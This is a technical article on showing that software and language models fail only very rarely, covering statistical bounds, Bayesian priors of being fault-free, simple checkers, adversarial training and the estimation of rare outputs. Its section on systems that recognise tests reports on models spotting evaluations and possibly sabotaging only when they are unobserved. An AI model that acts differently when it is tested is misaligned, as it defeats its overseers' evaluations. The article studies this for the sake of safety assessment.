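After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. It must already have run for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running another billion. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years. The rule of three gives a similar figure, requiring three billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in a billion hours.

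Finding and fixing faults also takes longer and longer. Littlewood and Strigini report data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times this new average. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve the system less. In one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

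A repair can introduce a new fault, so hours without a failure before the repair are weaker evidence about the program after it. This is a bigger problem for learned systems, because further training can change the response to any input. A developer who retrains a system after 6 million tests without a failure cannot simply count those tests toward the new version's total.

Combining clean tests with other kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose methods had always produced systems that met the requirement. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next system also meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, or 11/12 after ten. The benefit of having several independent teams write the same program is limited because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

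Their argument concerns what people can show before a system enters use. Extremely reliable systems do exist. US telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned this by running many switches for a long time.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a developer can run millions of conversations at once. If each test costs one cent, the 6.5 million clean tests at the running example's level cost about $65,000. Testing for a rate of one in 10¹¹, the target derived earlier for a 1% chance of any failure in a billion uses, costs $3 billion. A later section covers methods that can reach rarer failures than plain testing does.

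### Testing every input

A test can show that the failure rate is exactly zero if it covers every possible input and the system always responds to the same input in the same way. The result needs no confidence level because checking every case is a proof.

If a controller has 1,000 equally likely inputs and passes tests on 999 of them, its failure rate could still be one in 1,000. If it also passes on the last input, the rate must be zero. The highest failure rate consistent with the results therefore reaches zero after a finite number of tests, whereas the bound for random tests only approaches zero.

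At a million tests per second, a controller that reads one 32-bit number takes 72 minutes to test completely. One that reads a 64-bit number takes about 585,000 years. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the times grow quickly with the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length in tokens | Possible prompts | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
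| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 198,000 years |
| 100 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | about 10⁴⁵⁶ years |

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but the rest are too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

The system must also have no hidden inputs. If its answers depend on earlier conversations, its input is the whole history. If its answers are partly random, one test per input is not enough, because an input with a 0.0003 chance of failure passes a single test 99.97% of the time.

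### Tests unlike real use

When evaluators can test only a sample, the bound applies to the distribution the sample came from. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

A bound on the failure rate in tests can be converted to a bound in use if no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. Each term p(x)q(x) in the formula for the failure rate is then at most c times as large in use, so the failure rate is too. After n tests with no failures, the bound on the failure rate in use is about 3c/n. If c is 10, the evaluator needs ten times as many tests for the same bound as when c is 1.

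No finite c exists if the tests leave out some inputs, as in the earlier example of Portuguese questions. If one use in 1,000 is in Portuguese, the bound on the overall failure rate after a million clean tests in English is about one in 1,000 instead of three in a million. More tests in English cannot lower it below one in 1,000.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system may also respond differently because an input looks like a test. Souly and colleagues tried to make their simulation realistic by copying Claude Code's tools and prompts. On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. The models recognised the sabotage tests much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

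Better simulation may not solve this, because an opportunity to sabotage important research is itself suspicious. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught. If so, they could run any number of tests without seeing sabotage.

Training can widen the difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained language models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of tests can make a model look safer than it is. Descriptions of evaluations are common on the internet, so a model could learn about them without the developer intending it.

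The effect is hard to correct for. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a blog post that discusses these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

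As a rough illustration, suppose 43% of 10,000 clean tests were worthless for this reason and the rest were as informative as real use. The bound would rise from 3.0 to 5.3 in 10,000. But if the system recognised exactly the tests that gave it a chance to do harm, the remaining 5,700 would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it has that chance in real use.

### Clustered failures

The rule of three also requires independent tests. If an evaluator writes 100 variations on each of 100 questions, and the system always passes or fails all the variations on a question together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100 independent ones. The bound is then about 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give. Evaluators often widen their error bars to allow for such clusters, but the usual correction still gives error bars of zero width when there are no failures, because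 it is calculated from how much each result differs from the average, and none of them differ.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster in time. A self-driving car may enter difficult conditions and make a series of mistakes, or an initial failure may corrupt a program's memory and cause further failures. In the model they use, the chance of failure depends on whether the previous use failed. Let x be the overall failure rate and λ the chance that the next use after a failure also fails.

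1. In the long run, the system starts failing as often as it stops. If a is the chance of failing straight after a success, then (1 − x)a = x(1 − λ).
2. So a = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x), which is much smaller than x if λ is close to 1.
3. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − x)(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. If λ = x, the uses are independent and this is (1 − x)ⁿ, as before.

A system that fails independently on 3 in 10,000 uses passes all 10,000 tests about 5% of the time. If λ is 0.99, so that failures come in runs of 100 on average, a system with the same failure rate passes them all about 97% of the time. A system that fails on 1% of uses, in runs of 10,000 on average, passes them all about 98% of the time.

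Salako and Zhao found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. The last example helps to explain why. A clean record is consistent with both a very reliable system and a bad one that is between long runs of failures, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against long runs. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests can eventually lower that confidence. But assuming independence is not always too optimistic, and they identify conditions under which it makes little difference.

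Even counting the tests can be difficult. In Souly and colleagues' simulation, a second language model plays the user. If the model being evaluated refuses or mentions being tested, the second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. One scenario may then contain several attempts with the same beginning, and counting each as an independent test would make the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

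### Failures that the judge misses

A test looks clean if the judge overlooks its failures. If the judge detects each failure independently with probability d, the rate of detected failures is d times the true rate, and the bound rises to about 3/(dn). With d = 0.8, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean tests is 3.7 in 10,000 instead of 3.0. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

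Souly and colleagues used a language model to judge whether sabotage had occurred. It flagged a small share of the conversations, but when people reviewed a sample of these, all were false alarms, mostly cases where the tested model had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. Reviewing flagged conversations does not uncover failures that the judge missed. Souly and colleagues also note that the judge was hard to tune because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage.

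An evaluator can estimate d by planting known failures among the conversations and counting how many the judge finds. This estimate has the same limitation as the original test, because a judge that finds all 50 planted failures may still miss up to 5.8% of such failures in the long run, at 95% confidence. It may miss a larger share of real failures if they are harder to spot than planted ones.

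## The probability that the failure rate is exactly zero

Tests without failures on a sample of inputs never rule out every positive failure rate. An assessor can conclude more by using other evidence to assign a prior probability that the rate is exactly zero. Researchers in software reliability treat "exactly zero" and "very small" as separate claims because they lead to very different predictions about long use.

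### Surviving a lifetime of use

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, worked out how the two claims are related. Let P be the probability that a program is fault-free, and suppose that a faulty program fails on each use independently with probability θ. The chance of T uses without a failure is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ.

The second term is the chance that the program is faulty but has not failed yet. It shrinks towards zero as T grows, while P stays the same, so the chance of survival never drops below P.

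Assessors who rely only on failure statistics usually take P to be zero. Bertolino and Strigini calculated what this implies for three systems.

| System | Uses in its lifetime | Survival if θ = 10⁻⁹ | If θ = 10⁻⁷ | If θ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant | 60 | 0.99999994 | 0.999994 | 0.94 |
| Flight-critical system in one airliner type | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.698 | about 0 |
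| Critical system in one car model | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |

The nuclear plant needs its protection system twice a year for 30 years. The airliner figure assumes 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, and the car figure a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for 10 years.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is nearly good enough for the nuclear plant, but for the car model, even one in a billion leaves only a 5% chance that no car ever has a failure. Raising that chance to 90% would require a rate of about 3.5 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 85 billion failure-free tests. A 90% probability that the software is fault-free gives the same assurance for the whole lifetime, without an estimate of θ.

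The probability that a program is fault-free also carries over to new conditions better than a failure rate does. A failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, but as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, a fault-free program remains fault-free wherever the range of inputs and the required responses are the same.

However, P doesn't measure how bad the program is if it does have faults. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. One realistic test can expose a fault like that, so Bertolino and Strigini recommend testing even when P is high.

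A particular program either has faults or does not, so a 90% probability that it is fault-free needs interpretation. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings. The probability can describe a population, such as the programs that a certain development process would produce, or an assessor's confidence in one program. The calculations below use the second meaning.

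### Updating on clean use

Strigini and Povyakalo combine this confidence with a record of operation without failures. Their prior distribution assigns probability p to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the remaining 1 − p over positive rates. In the simplest case, it puts all of the remainder on a single rate q.

1. A fault-free program passes n uses with probability 1, and a faulty one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.
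2. The overall chance of n clean uses is therefore p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is fault-free, given n clean uses, is p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ].
4. The chance of n + m clean uses is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Dividing this by the result of step 2 gives the chance of m more clean uses after the first n.

If the assessor considers many positive rates possible, the powers of 1 − q are replaced by their averages over those rates.

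Suppose p is 0.5 and a faulty program would fail once in 10,000 uses.

| Clean uses so far | Probability of being fault-free | Chance of surviving another 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 50,000 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 |

After 10,000 uses without failure, the 0.83 probability that the program survives again is the sum of a 0.73 probability that it is fault-free and a 0.10 probability that it is faulty but still survives.

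The term (1 − q)ⁿ tends to zero as n grows but is positive for every n, as long as q is below 1. The probability that the program is fault-free therefore tends to 1 but never reaches it, even if the program is fault-free.

An assessor who puts no lump of probability on a failure rate of exactly zero can never gain any confidence that the system will run forever without failing. Any positive rate eventually produces a failure, so the chance of m more clean uses tends to zero as m grows, whatever the record so far. The same happens in Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no other information. If the assessor includes the lump, the chance that the system never fails equals the current probability that it is fault-free, which is 0.73 after 10,000 clean uses in the example.

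### The worst case

The example assumes that the assessor knows how often a faulty program would fail, which is rarely true. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but experts on critical software get very little.

A prior that looks cautious can lead to high confidence after little testing. Suppose the probability p that a program is fault-free is 0.5 and, if it is faulty, all failure rates are equally likely. A faulty program then fails on half of all uses on average. But most such programs would fail within a few uses, so 99 clean uses are enough to raise the probability that the program is fault-free from 50% to 99%.

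Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the distribution of positive rates that gives the lowest chance of future survival. The calculation is short if p is 0.5 and the future period is as long as the past one:

1. Let X = (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a program with failure rate q passes n uses. Write E[X] for the average of X over the possible positive rates. The chance of surviving another n uses is then (1 + E[X²]) / (1 + E[X]).
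2. The average of a square is at least the square of the average. With x = E[X], the chance is therefore at least (1 + x²)/(1 + x), and it equals this when only one positive rate is possible.
3. The derivative of (1 + x²)/(1 + x) is zero when x² + 2x − 1 = 0, which gives x = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.
4. At that point, the chance of survival is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.828.

An assessor who starts with a 50% probability that the failure rate is zero should therefore give at least an 82.8% chance that any period without failures will be followed by another of the same length. For 10,000 uses, this chance is lowest if the nonzero rate is about 0.000088, close to the 0.0001 in the example. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would probably not cause one in the next 10,000 uses.

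For other values of p, the same steps give a minimum of 2√p/(1 + √p). This is 97.4% if p is 0.9 and 18% if p is 0.01.

When the future period is much longer than the past one, the worst case falls back towards p, because the worst rate is then too low to have shown up in the past but high enough to cause a failure eventually. In the example, 10,000 clean uses raised the probability of being fault-free from 0.5 to 0.73, but if a faulty program failed only once in a million uses, the same 10,000 uses would raise it to just 0.5025. For any given positive rate, enough clean uses bring the probability as close to 1 as desired, but no single number of uses is enough for every rate.

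In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that this reasoning explains how aircraft certification works. Flight tests before certification might include only 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million. But regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months with a small fleet. Failure-free operation during those months then supports a prediction for the next period with a larger fleet.

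If each period is as long as all earlier use combined, 16 periods are enough to get from 1,000 flights to more than 62 million. With p = 0.9, the worst-case chance of surviving each period is 97.4%. Multiplying these chances gives only 65% for all 16, which is too low because no single failure rate is the worst one for every period. The true figure is at least 90%, the value of p. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers whether they find this account plausible and whether realistic values of p are high enough to support it.

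### What a single failure does

No amount of failure-free use brings the probability that a system is fault-free to 1, but a single failure brings it to exactly zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the worst-case method to records that include failures, and to assessors who give separate probabilities to several bands of failure rates.

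If the assessor has stated only the probability that the rate is zero, a single failure also reduces the worst-case chance of future survival to zero, however many successes there have been. This is because the assessor hasn't ruled out that a faulty system fails on almost every use. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this result is too pessimistic, arguing that it only reflects how little the assessor was willing to claim. To avoid the result, the assessor needs evidence to support a probability for a rate of zero and for each of at least three ranges of positive rates.

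In one of their examples, the assessor assigns a probability of 90% to a failure rate of zero, 9% to positive rates up to one in a million, 0.9% to rates between one in a million and one in 100,000, and the remaining 0.1% to higher rates. As clean uses accumulate, the worst-case chance that the next 10,000 uses will also be clean tends to 1. After even one failure, that chance can never rise above 90.5%. The failure rules out a rate of zero, and in the worst case the rates that were assigned 9% are so close to zero that it practically rules them out too. That leaves a rate of one in 100,000, which gives a 90.5% chance of 10,000 clean uses.

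This caution requires a much longer record. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 clean uses to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. An assessor who accepts only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three bands of failure rates, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861. If the record includes one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 uses.

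Strigini and Povyakalo regard the sensitivity to a single failure as an advantage, since engineers already react this way. When a product fails after being thought practically free of design faults, they normally withdraw and repair it. The repaired version is a new product and needs a new prior. A learned system retrained every few weeks would need a new prior each time.

### A complex channel and a simple one

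A fault-free component can protect a system whose other parts are known to fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station had two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults, and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The second was hard-wired and simple enough that such a claim might have been possible.

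Let a be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and let b be the probability that the simple channel, B, has at least one fault.

1. The reactor protection fails only if both channels fail, so B must be faulty.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is faulty does not depend on which demand arrives. Given a and b, the events "A fails" and "B is faulty" are therefore independent, and the probability of both is ab.

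The system's failure rate is therefore at most ab. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the bound is one in 100,000. If two ordinary channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, their joint failure rate is usually higher than one in a million, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

The product also understates the benefit over long use. An ordinary system with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each use has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million uses without failure. The paired system has at least a 99% chance, because it never fails if B is fault-free.

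This assumes that nothing can make both channels fail at once. A faulty sensor or a misunderstood requirement might, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes. They consider one in 100,000 a plausible and cautious value, which doubles the bound in the example to about two in 100,000. Lowering both a and b to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total slightly above one in 100,000.

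### Prior confidence in a learned system

For ordinary software, Bertolino and Strigini thought that a probability above 90% that the failure rate is zero could be plausible in two situations. The program might do something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines that people have checked intensively. Or the claim might cover only particular failures that a formal proof or rigorous checks exclude. They considered the probability negligible for word processors and large telephone switching programs.

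If a language model samples from a full softmax and some possible output is unsafe, its failure rate is above zero in exact arithmetic, so an assessor should assign no prior probability to a rate of exactly zero. A system that always chooses its top-scoring output could have a failure rate of zero, but the assessor would need evidence for that.

The record of similar products is a natural source of evidence, but even for ordinary software it can show only that earlier products ran for a long time without a known failure, not that they were fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest moving the lump of probability from zero to a rate very close to it, which Zhao calls "quasi-perfection". If that rate is one in 10¹⁵, the move lowers the chance of surviving a billion uses by less than one in a million, though it removes the guarantee for unlimited use.

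Learned systems have a much less encouraging record. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe that "AI systems do fail in operation". They give no probability to a failure rate of zero for self-driving cars, partly because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. They suggest a minimum rate such as one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. Salako and Zhao likewise describe the engineering goal for such cars as "safe enough" instead of perfect.

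Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also assume that a learned classifier is imperfect. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, and note that developers train classifiers on finite data from limited sensors. An assessor who thinks it too confident to assume their minimum failure rate can lower it, possibly to zero. But allowing rates arbitrarily close to zero does not assign a positive probability to a rate of exactly zero, so confidence in unlimited failure-free use would remain at zero.

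Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, are more hopeful. They divide a network's error rate into three parts:

- the error of the best possible classifier, which is above zero if, for example, people label the same picture differently,
- the further error of the best network with the chosen design, and
- the further error of the network that training actually produced.

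They argue that developers should try to reduce the last two parts to zero, and that an assessor may have some confidence that the developers succeeded. The goal is reasonable, but the evidence for that confidence is thin. They cite research showing that gradient descent can find the lowest possible loss on the training data, which does not guarantee a low error rate on new data. Even if developers succeeded completely, the error of the best possible classifier would remain, and it may not be zero.

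### A simple checker around a learned system

If nobody can justify a prior for the learned system, a developer can try to justify one for something simpler. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that the traditional approach to critical systems requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which people consider infeasible for AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge developers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on subsystems that do little more than bring the car to a safe stop. These may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods.

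If a fault-free checker would block every failure in the running example, and an assessor were 99% confident that the checker is fault-free, then by the product bound the failure rate would be at most 4.6 in a billion, ignoring common causes. The chance of a billion uses without a failure would be at least 99%, whereas the learned system alone would almost certainly fail at least once.

The checker must be simple for this to work. The braking check for a car approaching a wall needs only a short calculation, so a high probability that it is fault-free is plausible. If the checker is another neural network, a high prior probability that it is fault-free is as hard to justify as it is for the system being checked.

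A fault-free checker can still contribute to a failure if the rule it enforces is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, and its alarm triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

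False alarms therefore need their own limit, and its strictness should depend on what the alarm triggers. A false warning that pilots can investigate does little harm, but an automatic reset in mid-flight can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored rule from the safety argument for the whole system, since software can meet its own detailed specification while the system around it is failing. For an aircraft's fuel supply, they suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could reveal a problem before the tanks that feed the engines run low.

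A short program can check whether a language model's command would delete files outside a permitted folder, but not whether its medical advice is wrong in a way that could hurt someone. For harms like bad medical advice, assessors still depend on the model's own failure rate.

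## Measured rare failures in experiments and in use

Researchers have tried to lower a language model's failure rate as far as they can and to measure the rate that remains. In an experiment, they know how many times they ran the model and can check its outputs. When a model fails in public use, outsiders usually learn about the failure but not how many uses went well.

### A filter trained against attacks

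Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make failures at one simple task extremely rare. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adds a sentence to a short story and fails if a character is injured in that sentence. One language model wrote the sentences. A second, with 304 million parameters, scored each one for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above about 0.2%.

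At this very strict threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the quality of its output barely fell. People who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The researchers then used adversarial training, searching for inputs that made the system fail and training it on them. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, and another language model paraphrased them. The contractors then used a tool that highlighted the words influencing the filter's output and suggested replacements.

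| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to fool the filter without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool the filter with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The random test had 100,033 story snippets, of which 2.4% contained injuries. With or without adversarial training, the filter cut this to roughly 3 in 100,000 of the snippets it accepted. The strict threshold therefore accounted for nearly all of the measurable reduction.

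Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure, but the random test could not show whether it also lowered the failure rate. An intermediate version missed three injuries, and counts of two and three are too small to compare. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2 to 1 in 100,000 would have required about 2.4 million labelled snippets for each version. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable systems.

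The result therefore doesn't show whether the failure rate had reached a floor or was still falling. It does rule out a rate of zero, and people could still find a failure within an hour. The failures had become somewhat milder. In samples of ten, the worst failure that fooled the original filter implied that a character had lost a hand, and the worst that fooled the final filter implied that a character's father was dead. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the filter themselves.

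### Producing bad outputs on purpose

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad response directly only when the model happens to produce it. A response that turns up once in a million samples has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a training run of 100,000 samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, developed a method called RePULSe to deal with this problem:

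1. The main model produces responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes high-reward ones more likely.
2. A second model learns to produce low-reward responses that the main model might still give. Its target is proportional to π(y) exp(−k r(y)), where π(y) is the main model's probability of response y, r(y) is the reward and k is a positive constant. This resembles the optimum of training with a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed.
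3. The method weights the second model's responses to correct for differences from that target.
4. Training then directly lowers the main model's probability of those responses.

As the main model improves, the target shifts to the remaining failures. Each step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model in the main comparisons.

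The first experiment was small enough that the failure rate could be calculated exactly. A small language model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and failed if it used a word from a list of mostly swear words. With ordinary training, the failure rate fell quickly and then hardly changed, while with RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward.

The model could therefore reach a lower failure rate than the one at which ordinary training nearly stalled. Ordinary training might also have reached a lower rate with more steps, because a rate that falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, eventually looks flat too. Between steps 10,000 and 11,000, such a rate drops by only 9%.

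Average reward also did not reflect one kind of damage. By the end of the experiment, typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the reward model scored highly but nobody would want. The experiment had no KL penalty to preserve normal language.

Two larger experiments included the penalty and used 20,000 training prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke bad responses. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold.

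| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Test responses per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Smallest rate above zero that one run could record | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 95% upper bound if a run had no bad responses | 6 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

The bounds assume that responses are independent, but the tests drew several from each prompt. Neither experiment could have measured a rate as low as the running example's.

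The actual rates were probably much higher. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's responses and the worst 0.3% of the larger model's. They chose these shares so that the rewards were similar to those of the bad responses, which suggests failure rates of very roughly one in 10,000 for the smaller model and three in 1,000 for the larger.

For a given average return (reward minus the KL penalty), RePULSe produced fewer bad responses than the other methods, at least where bad responses were already rare. Suppressing bad responses too strongly reduced the average return. Near the end of training, lowering the failure rate further must reduce the return, because the policy with the highest return still gives bad responses a positive probability.

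This floor matters more when the penalty is stronger. The penalty's strength was 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. Suppose a bad response scores 10 points below the acceptable ones. By the formula from the section on training, the penalised optimum divides the odds of that response by e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) for the smaller model, but only by e⁵ (about 148) for the larger. If the larger model originally gave such responses 10% of the time, its rate at the optimum would be about 7 in 10,000, which the test could detect. The smaller model's floor would be far too low to detect, so any bad responses in its tests must have had other causes, such as incomplete training or prompts for which no response scored well.

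Doubling the length of training improved the ordinary methods only modestly. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to do worse relative to these methods when training is far from finished, because it makes fewer updates. They also warn that the second model may have little to learn from if the main model rarely fails to begin with, as is likely for the best current models.

### Rates too small to sample

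If a failure is too rare to appear in a test, researchers can try to estimate its probability indirectly. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial prompt, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose their top-scoring token, and a "failure" occurred when that token matched an arbitrarily chosen target.

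To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts of each kind. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling gives an estimate of zero about 94% of the time for a token with a probability of one in a million. The rest of the time its estimate is at least 15 times too high, because even one appearance in 65,536 runs gives an estimate of about 15 in a million.

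Importance sampling draws prompts that make the token more likely, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the token appears exactly when the last two words of a prompt are a particular pair, and each of those words has an independent probability of 1/1,000. The token's true probability is one in a million. If the tester raises each word's probability to 1/2, the token appears in a quarter of tests. Each appearance then counts as (1/1,000)²/(1/2)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, instead of 1. The average over all tests is a quarter of that, or one in a million.

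Wu and Hilton used the models' gradients to find suitable prompts. They also tried methods that need no example of the rare output. In one, they recorded the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its token scores, and split each record into two parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

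Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that each output has a probability of about one in 2²⁵⁶.

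### Estimates of exactly zero

Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The estimate can be zero whether the true probability is one in ten million or one in 10²⁰. An estimate of zero implies no failures in a billion uses, but a true rate of one in ten million would produce about 100.

Zeros also make it hard to compare methods. If r is the true probability and v the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty for an error is

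r/v − ln(r/v) − 1.

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Each method's estimates were therefore adjusted with a fitted formula that replaces zero with a small positive number. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which the developer of a real system does not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a different penalty:

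∫ (t − r)/(t + s)ᵃ dt, with t running from r to v.

Here s is a tiny positive number, and a sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With s = 0 and a = 2, this is Wu and Hilton's penalty. When s is positive, the denominator is never zero, so the penalty is finite even at v = 0. The penalty is zero only when v = r, so honest estimates still score best.

With a = 1.5, guessing too low or too high by the same factor brings about the same penalty. Parulekar and Liu also rescale the penalties so that common and rare events count equally. With this rescaling and the s they used for a = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 3. The penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion, and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. Scoring a method this way still requires the true probabilities, but the estimates don't have to be adjusted with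 them first.

### A chain of likelier events

Parulekar and Liu also developed a new way to make the estimates, based on a technique called multilevel splitting. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones:

1. Record the network's activations on a sample of prompts, and fit a probability distribution to them that allows for extreme values.
2. Draw many artificial activations from this distribution. For each one, calculate the margin, which is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The rare event is a margin of at least zero.
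3. Choose a threshold that a fair share of the margins exceed. Note the share and discard the activations below the threshold.
4. Fill the gaps with copies of the survivors, and move the copies about at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero. The product of the shares is the estimate.

If half the activations survive each round, 17 rounds are enough for an event with a probability of about one in 130,000, and 30 rounds for about one in a billion. The method does not require a one-in-a-billion event to happen by chance.

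When the penalty was about equal for high and low estimates, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When the penalty was much larger for low estimates, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer who mainly worries about missing a danger might therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

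The main weakness of the new method is that its fitted distribution may not match the network's real activations, especially at the extremes. Some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text, so the method could give a positive estimate for a token that no prompt can produce. A positive estimate therefore does not rule out a true rate of zero.

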